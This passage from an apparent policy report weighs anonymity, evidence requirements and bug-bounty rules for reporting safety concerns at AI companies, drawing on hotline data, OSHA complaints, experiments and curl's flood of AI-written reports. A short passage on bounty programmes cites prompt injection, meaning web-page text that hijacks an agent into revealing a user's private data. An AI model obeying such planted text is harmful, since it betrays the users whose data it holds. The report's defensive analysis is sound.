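| Telephone hotline | 25% | 50% | 33% |
| Web form | 34% | 71% | 39% |
| Other, such as conversations and emails | 41% | 3% | 60% |

If anonymity made no difference within any of these routes, named reports would still have a rate of about 51% and anonymous ones about 38%, a gap of 13 points out of the 16. This calculation mixes medians with shares of all reports and overlaps with the one about subjects, so it shows only that differences between routes could explain most of the gap.

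Anonymity could still make reports less useful. Someone who reports to a manager in person can answer questions immediately, which may be why so many of those reports turn out to be true. Managers may also log a conversation only when it seems serious, which would raise the share of reports that prove true even if the evidence were no better.

Web forms receive more anonymous reports than telephone hotlines and have a higher substantiation rate. Luty suggests that people who write down what they saw give a fuller account. In Ethico's data, however, hotlines with professional staff had substantiation rates 13 to 15 points above those of less structured channels (Park, 2026, *The 2026 Hotline & Investigation Management Benchmark Report*). Ethico sells that kind of hotline, but both findings could be right if a good form gets more detail than a poor interviewer and less than a good one.

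These rates don't fully show the effect of missing follow-up, because NAVEX leaves out cases that investigators closed for lack of information. At the typical organisation, about seven in ten anonymous reporters never came back, so investigators couldn't ask them more questions. Suppose a company closes 100 named reports and 100 anonymous ones, including five named and 30 anonymous reports closed for lack of information. If it confirmed the rest at NAVEX's rates of 50% and 34%, it would confirm about 48 named reports and 24 anonymous ones. The gap would be 24 percentage points instead of 16.

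To find out whether investigators try less hard, a study has to show them the same allegation with and without a name.

### Experiments with directors and auditors

The best-known study of this kind is not usable. *Effects of Anonymous Whistle-Blowing and Perceived Reputation Threats on Investigations* (Hunton and Rose, 2011) described an experiment in which 83 audit committee members judged an allegation of false financial reporting by senior executives. The allegation came from either an anonymous or a named source, and posed either a high or a low threat to the committee member's own reputation. The members supposedly found the anonymous version less credible and gave less money to investigate it.

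The journal retracted the paper in 2015, after Rose asked it to. According to the notice, reproduced in Retraction Watch's *Former accounting prof adds his 32nd retraction* (2015), Hunton had generated the data and did not provide evidence that they were valid. His university had already found compelling evidence that he fabricated data in two other studies without his co-authors' knowledge. The study is therefore not evidence for or against its result, which still appears in articles for accountants, including one in the Journal of Accountancy.

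A similar experiment with internal auditors has not had this problem. For the doctoral dissertation *The Effects of Reputation Threat and Whistle-Blowing Report Source*, Guthrie (2008) recruited 47 chief audit executives, who run companies' internal audit departments, and 47 deputies. They averaged 13 years' experience in internal audit. Each read a case about an allegation of financial wrongdoing, rated its credibility and decided how many resources to spend on investigating it. Guthrie varied whether the source was anonymous and whether the wrongdoer had got around the company's controls or exploited a weakness in them. A weakness would embarrass the auditors, who had already reviewed the controls.

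The auditors found the anonymous allegation less credible, but did not assign it significantly fewer resources. Their comments suggested that they had noticed their doubts, set them aside and meant to investigate fully. The published version, *Chief Audit Executives’ Evaluations of Whistle-Blowing Allegations* (Guthrie, Norman and Rose, 2012), reports on 79 participants and also finds that anonymous reports were judged less credible.

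The results for the embarrassing allegation are less consistent. In both versions, the auditors found it less credible. The dissertation found no significant difference in the resources they assigned to it, but in the published paper they assigned it more resources. Guthrie also concluded that auditors were more diligent than directors, but that comparison relied on Hunton and Rose's data, so it can't be relied on either.

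This is modest evidence against the explanation that investigators try less hard. With about 24 people in each of the four groups, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. The auditors were spending imaginary money and knew that a researcher would read their answers. They also decided only how to begin, whereas a real investigator may give up after a few weeks because nobody replies. In NAVEX's data, anonymous cases take only a few days longer to close than named ones, so there is no sign that companies drop them quickly, though some of that time may be spent waiting for answers.

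A name can also count against the reporter. Park warns that a reporter's identity influences how investigators receive a concern, and that companies may apply different standards depending on the reporter's seniority or department. An investigator who would dismiss the engineer because she works on delivery software rather than safety might take the same account more seriously without her name.

### Signed and unsigned safety complaints

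The closest real comparison for signatures comes from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces workplace-safety law in the United States. OSHA's *Field Operations Manual* divides complaints into formal and non-formal. A formal complaint is written, alleges an imminent danger or a violation that exposes employees to harm, and is signed by at least one current employee or employee representative. Any other complaint from a worker is non-formal.

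OSHA tells workers in *How to File a Safety and Health Complaint* that signed complaints are more likely to lead to an inspection. A formal complaint that gives reasonable grounds can oblige OSHA to inspect the workplace. OSHA usually handles a non-formal complaint by contacting the employer by telephone, fax or letter and asking for a response, unless the hazard sounds grave enough for a visit. OSHA also promises confidentiality, so a signed complaint to the agency is a confidential report.

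Suppose signed and unsigned complaints are equally accurate. OSHA receives 100 of each, and 40 in each group concern a real and serious hazard. It inspects after every signed complaint, but after only the 20 unsigned ones that sound worst.

| Invented example | Signed | Unsigned |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints | 100 | 100 |
| Real serious hazards | 40 | 40 |
| Inspections | 100 | 20 |
| Serious violations found | 40 | 14 |
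| Violations per 100 complaints | 40 | 14 |
| Violations per 100 inspections | 40 | 70 |

Signed complaints look almost three times as good as unsigned ones when violations are counted per complaint, but unsigned complaints look much better when violations are counted per inspection. Both differences come entirely from the rule about when to inspect. The 26 hazards that inspectors never saw may have led to a letter and a repair, but would not appear as violations.

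Workers choose whether to sign, which distorts the comparison further. Someone who has read OSHA's advice and badly wants an inspection will sign, while someone with a small worry may just telephone. A union representative who signs a complaint may also know how to describe a hazard in OSHA's terms. But the workers with the most dangerous employers may be the most afraid to sign.

Government audits have not separated these effects. In *How Effective Are OSHA's Complaint Procedures?* (1979), the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that most of the complaints it reviewed did not seem to concern serious hazards or involve violations. It also found that the information OSHA first received was generally vague, but that OSHA usually inspected anyway. GAO asked Congress to let OSHA settle even formal, signed complaints without an inspection if they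 did not involve a risk of death or serious injury. This suggests that a signature did not reliably identify the serious cases.

That September, OSHA began handling many less serious hazards without a visit. According to GAO's *The Effectiveness of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration's Complaint Procedures*, complaint inspections fell to about 27% of all OSHA inspections in the first four months of fiscal year 1980. Nobody had yet evaluated whether the new procedure missed hazards.

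A later GAO audit, from 2004, looked at inspections in the 2000 and 2001 financial years. Inspectors found serious violations at only half of the workplaces they visited because of a complaint. They did no better at workplaces that OSHA had chosen for their high injury rates in dangerous industries, according to the trade magazine ISHN. Workers' complaints were therefore about as good a guide to serious hazards as injury statistics. But the audit cannot show what a signature adds, because OSHA stopped classifying complaints as formal or non-formal in 1996, as Oregon OSHA explains, and restored the distinction only after the audit.

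The restored distinction also affects OSHA's records. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General (2023) criticised OSHA for not involving complainants and witnesses enough, and for failing to show that it had inspected in cases that met its criteria. OSHA disputed the report, replying in part that its staff have to document a decision not to investigate only when the complaint is formal (summarised in AIHA, 2023). An auditor checking whether OSHA was right to turn away unsigned complaints may therefore find no reasons on file.

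A fair test would send inspectors to a random sample of workplaces from both groups, whatever the complaint said. No published study appears to have done this. OSHA's experience is evidence that a regulator can accept unsigned complaints while owing more to people who sign, but it doesn't show that signed complaints are more accurate.

AI companies could misread their own records in the same way. Anthropic's duty to investigate and document covers only formal reports, so those reports will account for nearly all the confirmed problems, even if informal questions pointed to just as many. Copying OSHA's rule would also exclude some useful people from the stronger treatment, because a complaint from a former employee or an outside evaluator does not become formal when they sign it.

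### Rising anonymity and fear

Some compliance specialists see a growing share of anonymous reports as a warning about the employer. In *Increased Anonymous Reporting is a Signal Compliance Leaders Cannot Ignore*, the employment lawyer Keating (2026) describes a range of workplaces, from those where nobody reports, to those where people report but hide their names, to those where people report in person. Keating cites Ethico's finding that the number of self-identified reporters fell by 5% in a year, the largest such reversal in its data, and attributes the trend mainly to fear of retaliation and job insecurity.

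Keating also cites a survey in which 93% of employees said they were inclined to report misconduct, but only 50% of those who saw it reported it. That gap does suggest that employees fear reporting or doubt it will help. The evidence for a rise in anonymity is weaker. NAVEX's median share of anonymous reports rose one percentage point in 2025, after falling two the year before, and it was above 60% around 2010.

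A larger anonymous share can also be a good sign. Suppose a company receives ten named reports and ten anonymous ones. The next year it advertises its hotline better, and ten more people, who would otherwise have kept quiet, report anonymously. The anonymous share rises from 50% to 67%, though nobody has become more afraid. Something like this may have happened on a small scale among NAVEX's customers in 2025. Multiplying NAVEX's medians gives rough estimates: from 2024 to 2025, named reports per 100 employees rose from 0.72 to 0.74 and anonymous ones from 0.85 to 0.91. If these estimates are right, the extra anonymous reports did not replace named ones.

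Luty argues that, in general, anonymous reports can give a company information it might not get otherwise. Kaplan and Schultz found that people with an anonymous hotline became less likely to use named channels, so the company would have got some of that information anyway. How much anonymous reporting adds depends on how many anonymous reporters would have given their names if they had to.

NAVEX's rates give a rough break-even point for requiring names. Investigators would confirm about seven of 20 anonymous reports. If the company required names and investigators confirmed half of the reports that still arrived, 14 of the 20 people would have to come forward for the company to find as many true reports. This estimate favors named reporting, because it assumes that adding names would raise the confirmation rate all the way to half. If anonymous cases also end more often for lack of information,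 as in the earlier example, only about ten people would have to come forward. Nobody has measured how many would do so at an AI company. In the garment factories in Bangladesh, only about one in six victims of physical harassment had reported it inside the company, so 14 out of 20 seems a lot to expect from frightened people.

Keating would keep anonymous channels open, and recommends training managers, protecting people who report, and setting up ways to write back to anonymous reporters. Park goes further and suggests public targets for reducing the anonymous share. Such targets are risky because the easiest way for a company to meet them is to make anonymous reporting harder. It would be safer to track the anonymous share alongside the total number of reports, and to worry when named reports fall and nothing replaces them.

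### What a two-way channel can repair

The invented exchange below shows how a two-way anonymous channel, such as the mailbox in the European AI Office's whistleblower tool, could change an investigation's result.

The engineer writes that the pathogen test is marked "complete", but that she can find results only for an earlier version of the model. The investigator asks where she looked and whether anyone told her that the team had skipped the test. She names the folder and says that nobody told her, and that her only evidence is the missing file. The investigator now knows to look for the file before questioning anyone about a decision to skip the test.

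Two days later the investigator writes that the results were on a restricted server, under the new model's name. With a one-way form, the case would have ended there as unsubstantiated. Instead, the reporter logs in, reads the message and asks which build the testers used. The investigator says it was build 212. She replies that customers received build 219, which had a further week of training, so the team had tested a model that the company never released.

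The channel made up for several weaknesses in her first message. The investigator learned how she had got her information, and she could correct a mistaken answer before the case closed. She also found out that someone had taken her seriously.

Her answers could still reveal who she is, and the more useful they are, the easier she is to identify. Perhaps 50 people could have noticed the missing file, but far fewer would know which build went to customers. The investigator can reduce the risk by asking about every recent release, not just this one, and by keeping her messages out of the case file that managers see. A careful investigator would also tell her that she can decline a question.

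The channel depends on her coming back. If she had been among the seven in ten who never do, the investigator would have closed the case on the wrong build. Waiting for replies also takes time, and Park reports that substantiation rates fall as cases age, because evidence degrades and witnesses leave. If a reporter dares to log in only from home, once a fortnight, asking four questions can take two months. An AI company could ask for the most important facts on the first screen (which model, which test, how the reporter knows) and tell the reporter when to check for a reply.

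A reporter who uses only an anonymous mailbox also can't easily prove that she works at the company, be interviewed in person, or serve as a named witness if the case reaches a court. These limits would matter most if she alone had heard a manager order the team to skip the test, because the company might then have only her word against his. Keating suggests offering anonymous reporters a meeting with an independent outside investigator, who would know the reporter's identity but keep it from her employer.

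Park reports that 53–55% of callers who began a hotline call anonymously had identified themselves by the end, and credits how staff handled the call. The figure comes from a firm that sells hotline services, and some callers may have felt pressed to answer. Still, it suggests that a company can often get a caller's name by earning their trust during the conversation, without requiring it at the start.

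## Do evidence requirements keep out false reports or true ones?

People who can't meet an evidence threshold may never file a report, whereas an investigator who asks for evidence through a mailbox already has one. Supporters of thresholds expect that most of the people who give up will be mistaken. If well-informed people give up instead, the company gets fewer and worse reports.

### When a stricter form finds more

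In a hypothetical example, an AI company with an open form receives 60 reports in a year, of which 18 are true and 42 are mistaken. With a strict form that requires documents and a signed account, it receives 20, of which 9 are true and 11 are mistaken. The strict form raises the share of true reports from 30% to 45%, but the company receives only half as many true ones.

If investigators can't tell true reports from false ones in advance and choose at random, the better form depends on how many reports they have time to investigate.

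| Investigations the company has time for | True cases found, open form (average) | True cases found, strict form |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6 | 9 |
| 30 | 9 | 9 |
| 60 | 18 | 9 |

The strict form finds more true reports when investigators have little time, because they waste less of it on false ones. It brings in 9 true reports in all. Under the open form, 30% of reports are true, so a company has to investigate 30 of them to find 9 true ones (9 ÷ 0.30 = 30). A company that can investigate more than 30 reports finds more true ones with the open form.

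Assuming that the company chooses which reports to investigate at random is also pessimistic. Suppose one short question, such as "Where did you look?", clears up half of the mistaken reports without an investigation. The open form then leaves 18 true reports and 21 mistaken ones, and 20 investigations find about nine true cases, as many as under the strict form. The company still has the other nine true reports on file.

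Now suppose the strict form mainly deters well-informed people, and brings in five true reports and 20 mistaken ones. Only 20% of its reports are true, compared with 30% under the open form. If the company has time for 20 investigations, it finds four true cases on average instead of six. If it can investigate every report, it finds five instead of 18.

At an AI company, requiring documents could easily keep out true reports and let in false ones. A tester who saw his manager cancel the pathogen test may be one of four people with the schedule that proves it, so attaching the schedule would point to him. A colleague who has only heard a rumour can attach a document that anyone could have downloaded. A requirement improves the mix of reports only if it is harder to meet for people who are mistaken than for people who are right. Asking for documents probably improves the mix for reports of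 padded expense claims, because an accuser who is wrong won't have a false receipt to attach. It may make the mix worse when the documents identify the sender.

An AI company that receives a few dozen reports a year could probably investigate all of them, so strict evidence requirements could only make it miss true cases. The SEC receives tens of thousands of tips, so it has a much better reason to ask for more evidence at the start.

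### An experiment on protection and proof

No AI company has published figures showing whom its form deters. A laboratory experiment can come closer to showing this, because the researchers know which reports are true. In *Whistleblower Protection*, Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider (2020) had 648 people, nearly all students at the University of Hamburg, play a game about misconduct at work. Anyone could file a report, but the researchers varied what a reporter needed to be safe from dismissal.

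The participants played 30 rounds in changing groups of four:

1. An employer chose whether to misbehave. Misconduct earned the employer 50 points and harmed a bystander, who lost 70 points, or 50 if someone detected it.
2. An employee saw what the employer had done and could report misconduct, truthfully or not.
3. A prosecutor, who saw only whether there was a report, decided whether to investigate. An investigation always revealed the truth, and a guilty employer paid a fine of 60 points.
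4. The employer could dismiss the employee, who then lost a wage of 40 points, unless the employee had protection.

Half of the employees produced less for the employer than a replacement would. They could expect to lose their jobs, so they had a reason to make a false report if it would protect them.

If there was misconduct, the prosecutor lost 10 points by investigating and 20 by doing nothing. If there was none, the prosecutor lost 20 points by investigating and none by doing nothing. A prosecutor interested only in points should therefore investigate when the chance of misconduct is above two in three.

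The table shows the results under four rules. In cells with two figures, the first is for less productive employees and the second is for more productive ones.

| | No protection | Protection for any report | Protection if the prosecutor investigates | Protection only if the investigation finds misconduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees who reported real misconduct | 76%, 64% | 97%, 89% | 90%, 81% | 92%, 80% |
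| Employees who reported misconduct that had not happened | 23%, 14% | 81%, 38% | 72%, 27% | 19%, 5% |
| Share of reports that were true | 71% | 58% | 54% | 76% |
| Share of reports that prosecutors investigated | 93% | 65% | 79% | 79% |

Protecting everyone who reported brought in more true reports and far more false ones. The rules in the last two columns differ only in whether the investigation has to find misconduct for the reporter to be protected, so comparing them is the best test of requiring proof. Adding that condition removed most of the false reports and barely changed the number of true ones.

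The stricter rule still didn't lead prosecutors to detect a larger share of misconduct, because they investigated 79% of reports under both rules. To maximize their payoffs, they should have ignored reports when only 54% were true and investigated all of them when 76% were. Mechtenberg and colleagues suggest that prosecutors underestimate how informative reports are once reporters have protection. Employers misbehaved less under the stricter rule, but protecting every reporter had no such effect. Under that rule, 38% of misconduct went undetected, compared with 29% when nobody had protection.

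An earlier draft, *Whistle-Blower Protection* (Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, 2017), made a stronger case for strictness. It called protection for any report "belief-based" and protection that depends on proven misconduct "fact-based", and concluded that easy protection might have unintended side effects. Prosecutors made the wrong decision, by missing misconduct or investigating needlessly, 41% of the time under the belief-based rule and 23% under the fact-based one. The published article dropped the labels and called for more research before anyone draws firm policy conclusions. The reduction in needless investigations is still a point in favour of strictness.

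The experiment leaves out uncertainty, the problem that matters most for AI safety concerns. Its employees always knew whether the employer had misbehaved, so every false report was deliberate. The engineer with the missing pathogen test doesn't know whether anyone skipped it, so a false report from her would be an honest mistake. Suppose she thinks there is a 60% chance that someone skipped it. The fact-based rule would protect her only if an investigator took up her report and it proved true. If investigators took up 79% of reports, as in the experiment, her chance of protection would be about 47%, compared with 79% for an employee in the experiment who saw misconduct. The rule could therefore silence many people who are right but unsure, even if it hardly discourages those who are certain. SB 53's "reasonable cause" standard doesn't have this effect, because she could be wrong and still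 be protected.

In the 2017 draft, the researchers also tested investigations that missed 30% of misconduct, and employees reported real misconduct about as often as before. This is mild evidence that unreliable investigators don't discourage true reports. But participants learned the result at once, while real proof can take years. Mechtenberg and colleagues mention a German nurse whose employer dismissed her after she truthfully reported misconduct. Several German courts upheld the dismissal before the European Court of Human Rights ruled in her favor.

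The invented example above depends on two further questions that the published article leaves to future research: how much proof should trigger an investigation, and what happens when investigators have limited capacity.

### The 2019 dispute over first-hand knowledge

On August 12, 2019, someone working for a US intelligence agency filed a complaint partly about President Trump's July 25 phone call with the Ukrainian president. The complainant had not heard the call. Critics soon alleged that officials had removed a requirement for first-hand knowledge just before the complaint arrived. Trump asked on Twitter who had changed the rules. According to The Hill's *Intel community watchdog appears to push back on Trump allegations* (2019), three Republican senators wrote to the inspector general of the intelligence agencies to ask about the reported change. One was Chuck Grassley, who later introduced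 the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. The senators said they knew of no federal regulation that required first-hand knowledge, and asked why the office might have had such a policy.

The inspector general's office (ICIG) replied on September 30 with its *Statement on Processing of Whistleblower Complaints* (2019). According to the statement, the form asked whether the complainant had first-hand knowledge, and had separate boxes for direct knowledge and for information from other employees. But an information sheet that came with the form said that the office needed "reliable, first-hand information" to find a complaint credible, and that it could not send Congress a complaint based only on what someone else had told the complainant.

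The statute contained no such rule. It required the complainant to work for an intelligence agency, as an employee or contractor, and to describe an "urgent concern", such as a serious abuse or violation of law in an intelligence activity. The inspector general then had 14 days to decide whether the complaint appeared credible. The office acknowledged that it had no power to add conditions.

The office also said that the complainant had used the same form it had used since May 2018, and had ticked both boxes. A preliminary review had found other information supporting the allegations. But the office admitted that people could "incorrectly" read the old material as requiring first-hand knowledge, and it had since written new forms. The Federalist (2019) presented this as an admission that the office had changed the forms. The office did change them, but only after the complaint arrived, so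 the change could not have helped this complainant. Lawfare, a site about law and national security, called the accusation a conspiracy theory.

The office understated the problem with its information sheet. The sheet said the office could not process second-hand information, so readers who concluded that they needed first-hand information had read it correctly. The office said it had rejected no complaint for lack of first-hand knowledge since its inspector general took over in May 2018. That doesn't rule out harm, because the sheet may have discouraged people from filing complaints in the first place.

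The form was much better than the sheet. Asking people how they know something helps with triage, and two boxes take seconds to tick. The harm comes from telling people that the wrong answer disqualifies them. Suppose the tester tells the engineer that his manager cancelled the pathogen test. He is too afraid to report it, so she does. Her account would be second-hand, but an investigator could check the test schedule the same afternoon.

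### What companies ask of outside researchers

AI companies expect more evidence from outside researchers than from their own staff. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025), which covers security flaws in the company's websites and applications, lists eight things a researcher should be prepared to provide. The policy is not meant for employees' safety concerns, but trying to fill in the list for the missing pathogen test shows what kind of problem such a list suits.

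| What Anthropic asks for | What the engineer could write |
|---|---|
| Type and severity of the flaw | She can't judge the severity without the test results |
| Technical details | The model, the checklist entry and the folder |
| Summary | One sentence |
| Steps to reproduce it | The steps of her search |
| Web address or location | The folder |
| Proof-of-concept scripts, screenshots or recordings | A screenshot of the checklist |
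| Possible impact, if applicable | A guess |
| Recommended fix, if any | Run the test on the released model |

The most important part of a security flaw report is the steps to reproduce the flaw, because a company can follow them and see the flaw for itself. The engineer's steps show only that she didn't find a file. Nobody can reproduce a decision to skip a test, so requiring a working reproduction suits flaws in a system much better than concerns about how people behaved.

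Anthropic also asks researchers to limit each report to one flaw and to mention any plans to publish. Contact details are optional. The company promises to acknowledge a report within three business days, but the Future of Life Institute gave it a score of 0 on acknowledging employees' reports within seven days.

Researchers who find a way around a model's safeguards report it to a separate email address. The list of eight items doesn't apply to them, but Anthropic asks for enough detail to replicate the problem. Anthropic's bounty programme is stricter. It pays nothing for a report that is not detailed enough to reproduce, and researchers must create their test accounts with an email address tied to their profile on HackerOne, a platform that runs such programmes.

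OpenAI (2026) launched a Safety Bug Bounty in March for risks that are not security vulnerabilities. One example is text on a web page that hijacks an AI agent and makes it reveal a user's private information. According to Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI's models misbehave and earn a reward*, the hijacking must work at least half the time to qualify. SecurityWeek reports that OpenAI pays up to $7,500 for severe problems that researchers can reproduce consistently.

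OpenAI's 50% rule excludes flukes, and it saves staff from trying something 100 times before they see it happen. But a language model can respond differently to the same text, and rare failures can be dangerous. A hijacking that works one time in 50 would fail OpenAI's test, even though an attacker who put the text in front of 1,000 agents could expect about 20 successes. The company could instead ask researchers how many times they tried and how often it worked. A report of four successes in 200 attempts is precise enough to check, and the company could then decide how much the problem matters.

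Some programmes also restrict who can report. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) requires researchers to apply, pass vetting and accept a nondisclosure agreement before they look for ways to extract dangerous biological information. That makes sense when the findings could help someone make a weapon, but someone who comes across the same flaw by accident needs another way to report it.

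### How AI-written reports overwhelmed curl

All these forms are based on the assumption that a detailed report takes some effort to write. Language models removed most of that effort. One of the best records of what followed comes from curl, a free data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices.

The curl project began paying for reports of security flaws in April 2019. Over the next five and a half years it received 477 reports. About 15% described real vulnerabilities, 19% described ordinary bugs, and 65% described neither. The bad reports usually took little effort to handle, because the team could reject the worst of them within minutes. In 2025, however, the share that proved to be vulnerabilities fell below 5%, according to *The end of the curl bug-bounty* by Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and lead developer. He blamed AI-written "slop" as well as worse reports from humans.

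False reports now looked like careful ones. Before the problem was at its worst, Stenberg had written, "The better crap we get, the worse the problem gets". Three or four people on a team of seven spent half an hour to three hours each on every report. With 20 reports for every real flaw, the team could spend 30 to 240 person-hours per flaw found.

The rewards made it worthwhile to send reports that were unlikely to succeed. By late 2024 the average payment was $1,220, so even a report with a 1% chance of success was worth about $12 to someone who could produce it in a few minutes. The recipients still had to spend time reading each one.

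In May 2025 curl began requiring every reporter to say whether they had used AI. Stenberg's announcement, quoted in Willison (2025), said that those who had could expect follow-up questions. According to LWN, this worked for three or four reports, and then people stopped admitting that they had used AI. Because nobody could check the answers, liars could avoid the extra trouble that honest reporters faced. Bans also failed, because a banned user could open a new account the next day.

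The project stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026 and left HackerOne. It returned to the platform about a month later but still paid no rewards, according to Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026).

The false reports then largely disappeared, although the number of reports kept rising. By April the project was receiving about twice as many as in 2025, and 15–16% of them were real vulnerabilities (Stenberg, 2026, *High-Quality Chaos*). Almost all the reporters had used AI.

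Removing the rewards probably helped, but it can't be the only cause, because much better AI tools appeared at about the same time. HackerOne dates the change to February. When Stenberg asked other projects informally, people from Firefox, the Linux kernel and more than 20 others told him they had seen the same trend. These projects are unlikely to have all changed their rewards in the same few weeks. The poor reports of 2025 therefore seem to have come partly from tools that could imitate a good report but could not yet find many real flaws.

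By May the team was receiving more than one report a day, or about one real vulnerability a week at that rate of confirmation. Before 2025 it had found about one a month. Stenberg was working more than ever and worried about his colleagues' health. A stricter form would give the team little relief unless it turned away reports of real flaws, because most of the work now comes from accurate reports.

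AI-written reports still have weaknesses. Stenberg complains in *ignore the slop* that they run to hundreds of lines and repeat themselves. AI is also poor at telling a vulnerability from an ordinary bug. About 43% of the vulnerability reports that curl received earlier in the year described real bugs that were not vulnerabilities (Stenberg, 2026). Stenberg would like a person to explain the problem briefly in the first paragraph.

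Employees can use the same tools. An engineer who writes poorly in English could use them to write a clear account, and rewording might hide a writing style that her colleagues would recognise. She would have to avoid pasting confidential details into another company's model. Investigators can no longer infer from a long, well-organised report that its author took trouble over it, and a clumsy report is no more likely to be wrong than before.

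### Which requirements still work

**A working reproduction** is still useful because the recipient can run it, and if it works, it doesn't matter who or what wrote it. But it no longer shows that the researcher put in much effort. Stenberg says that producing one used to be a complicated part of a researcher's work and is now "just a prompt or two". GitHub now treats a report as incomplete if it only describes what an attacker might do. It welcomes AI-assisted reports as long as the researcher has checked them and shows real harm with a working example. It asks for a short summary, reproduction steps with evidence, and a statement of the impact.

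Reproducing a flaw doesn't show how serious it is. In May 2026 someone used Anthropic's Mythos model to examine curl for Stenberg, and the report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours' work, the curl team concluded that one was a minor vulnerability, one was an ordinary bug, and three were false alarms about documented behaviour.

A refundable deposit would discourage people who send many weak reports. If a reporter pays $50 and gets it back only if the report is true, someone with a 5% chance of being right expects to lose $47.50, while someone with a 90% chance expects to lose $5. Stenberg rejected a fee because international payments and refunds would create more work, and because the fee would keep out some people who had found real flaws.

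A deposit would be much worse for an employee. The engineer, with her 60% chance of being right, would expect to lose $20 by reporting, and the payment could identify her. If the company that investigated her report also kept the deposits, it would profit a little each time it decided a report was wrong.

A reputation system is harder to evade when newcomers have to earn a score than when they start with a clean record. HackerOne lowers a user's reputation for bad reports, but this has little effect on someone who can open a new account. After receiving more than 30 reports in a month, the project behind the programming tool Node.js began requiring a minimum HackerOne score in January 2026 (Node.js' *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* (2026)). Since February 19, researchers without a score have had to contact the project's security staff through Slack instead.

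The records of curl's bounty suggest that a minimum reputation score could exclude valid reports. By late 2024 the project had made 69 payments to 27 people. The five most successful received 44 of them, so a reputation system would have recognised much of the best work. But the other 25 payments, more than a third, went to people who had each earned only one or two. Some of these people may have built a reputation on other projects, and some of the rest could have reported through a route like Node.js's Slack channel. Whistleblowers would fare worse, because most people who report a serious danger at their own company have never done so before.

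Identity checks stop a banned person from coming back under a new name, but they don't show that a report is true. HackerOne introduced them for its paid programmes between July and September 2026. Programmes without rewards remain open to unverified people, so the check applies where people have most reason to send junk. *Navigating the AI Wave* (Lee, 2026) reports that submissions in the third quarter were 130% higher than a year earlier, and that the proportion of useful ones was improving. HackerOne changed several other things in the same months, so the improvement can't be credited to identity checks alone.

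Among employees, an identity check is hardest on those with the most to fear. It is also less useful for employees, because a company of 2,000 people has at most 2,000 possible reporters and none of them can create a second identity. The risk comes from anonymous web forms that anyone can open from a personal device, including people who have never worked at the company. A company could reduce that risk by checking that the reporter is an insider without recording which one, as Harvard's prototype for Psst tries to do.

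The recipient can also use AI to sort reports instead of demanding more from the people who send them. HackerOne's AI agents now handle close to half of its volume by closing spam, duplicates and other clear-cut cases. Lee says they are at least as accurate as human analysts on these simpler decisions, and a person reviews the case if the researcher comments. In October, HackerOne was processing about 2.4 times as many reports as a year earlier, roughly in line with the growth in submissions. HackerOne sells this service, but the figures suggest that capacity can grow with the number of reports. In the invented example, a company that went from 20 investigations to 60 would do better with the open form.

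An AI company should be careful about copying the automatic closures. A second report of the same flaw is usually a waste of time on a bounty platform, but in a channel for employees, a second report of the missing pathogen test would be valuable corroboration. Software that closed it as a duplicate would lose that corroboration.

For concerns about conduct, a detail that the investigator can check, such as the folder where the engineer looked, is the closest thing to a working reproduction. Someone who invented the problem could also name a folder, perhaps with AI's help, but an investigator with access to the server could check it in a few minutes. A form could ask for one such detail and accept "I don't know" as an answer, so that someone with only a second-hand account could still submit a report.

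## Does form matter less than what happens after a report?

The engineer might not use even a form with a single box if she expects her manager to find out and punish her, or expects the company to do nothing. Shortening the form doesn't address either concern. Some people therefore think companies should worry less about the form and more about what happens after someone sends it.

Retaliation was common among the famous whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied, and many of them had doubted that anyone would act. Employees may also hold back for moral reasons, according to IZA World of Labor, which summarises labour research for policymakers. A simpler form removes none of these obstacles. But the form can matter too, at least for everyday mistakes, since hospital staff in Kuwait blamed it about as often as they blamed the lack of feedback.

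### Testing companies' hotlines

People may expect companies to ignore reports. To test whether they do, Soltes (2020), in *Paper Versus Practice*, sent invented concerns to the hotlines of large American companies. About a fifth had some obstacle to reporting, and about 10% did not respond in time.

Soltes' *The Difficulty of Being Good* (2018), an earlier version of the study, gives more detail. He randomly selected 250 of 685 large and medium-sized listed companies and wrote four questions with advice from compliance officers. Over two months, he sent the questions through web forms, or by email where a company had no form. He asked for anonymity each time and went back for the answer about two weeks later.

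| Concern | Closed or unanswered after two weeks | Average response time |
|---|---|---|
| A city councillor wants to use the company's car park for his child's school | 9.9% | 5.1 days |
| Someone is holding back invoices | 7.5% | 4.1 days |
| A photograph shows a colleague at a neo-Nazi rally | 11.6% | 4.2 days |
| A manager gives a client's account to staff who drink with the client | 11.2% | 5.3 days |

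Soltes also checked whether the companies' telephone lines, websites and email addresses worked. At 49 companies at least one did not work properly, and he could not test another 19, because some companies showed the contact details only to people logged in to their internal networks. Most of the problems were on websites. The most common was a link to the hotline provider's general page, where a visitor could not find the right company's form. One email hotline described as anonymous accepted messages only from employees' work accounts. At another company, the employee who answered the hotline told Soltes he had the wrong number, then used caller ID to call him back and say it was the right one.

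A company with one broken channel may have another that works, so the 20% does not mean that a fifth of companies were unreachable. But someone whose email bounces can't report that way, however much they trust the company. Anyone at an AI company could easily find these faults by opening the link in the staff handbook once a month.

The response times suggest that employees who expect no reply from a large company are usually too pessimistic, but a reply doesn't mean the company will investigate. When Soltes asked about the car park, 46 companies gave a definite answer without requesting more information, and they split almost evenly between yes and no. Two companies referred the question about invoices to human resources. Someone might similarly mistake the engineer's missing test result for a quarrel between teams.

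Soltes also quotes a manager at the security company ADT, which received more than 100 allegations of fraud a year. The manager said nobody investigated them properly before 2014. More than seven hotline calls over two years had pointed to one theft scheme, which cost ADT over $100,000. Acting on the first call might have kept the loss to $7,000.

The study offers little evidence about retaliation because Soltes had no job to lose. He asked for advice instead of accusing anyone, which probably made his questions easier to answer. He did not reply when companies asked him for details. He also knew to check back for the answer. Most anonymous reporters in NAVEX's data never check back, so they would miss even a prompt reply and might conclude that nobody had read their report.

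### Internal reports and later lawsuits

If companies act on reports, those that receive more should have fewer serious problems later. Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch looked for this pattern in NAVEX's records from more than 900 listed American companies. Their summary, *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), compares companies by how actively staff and managers used the internal reporting system, measured partly by the number of reports.

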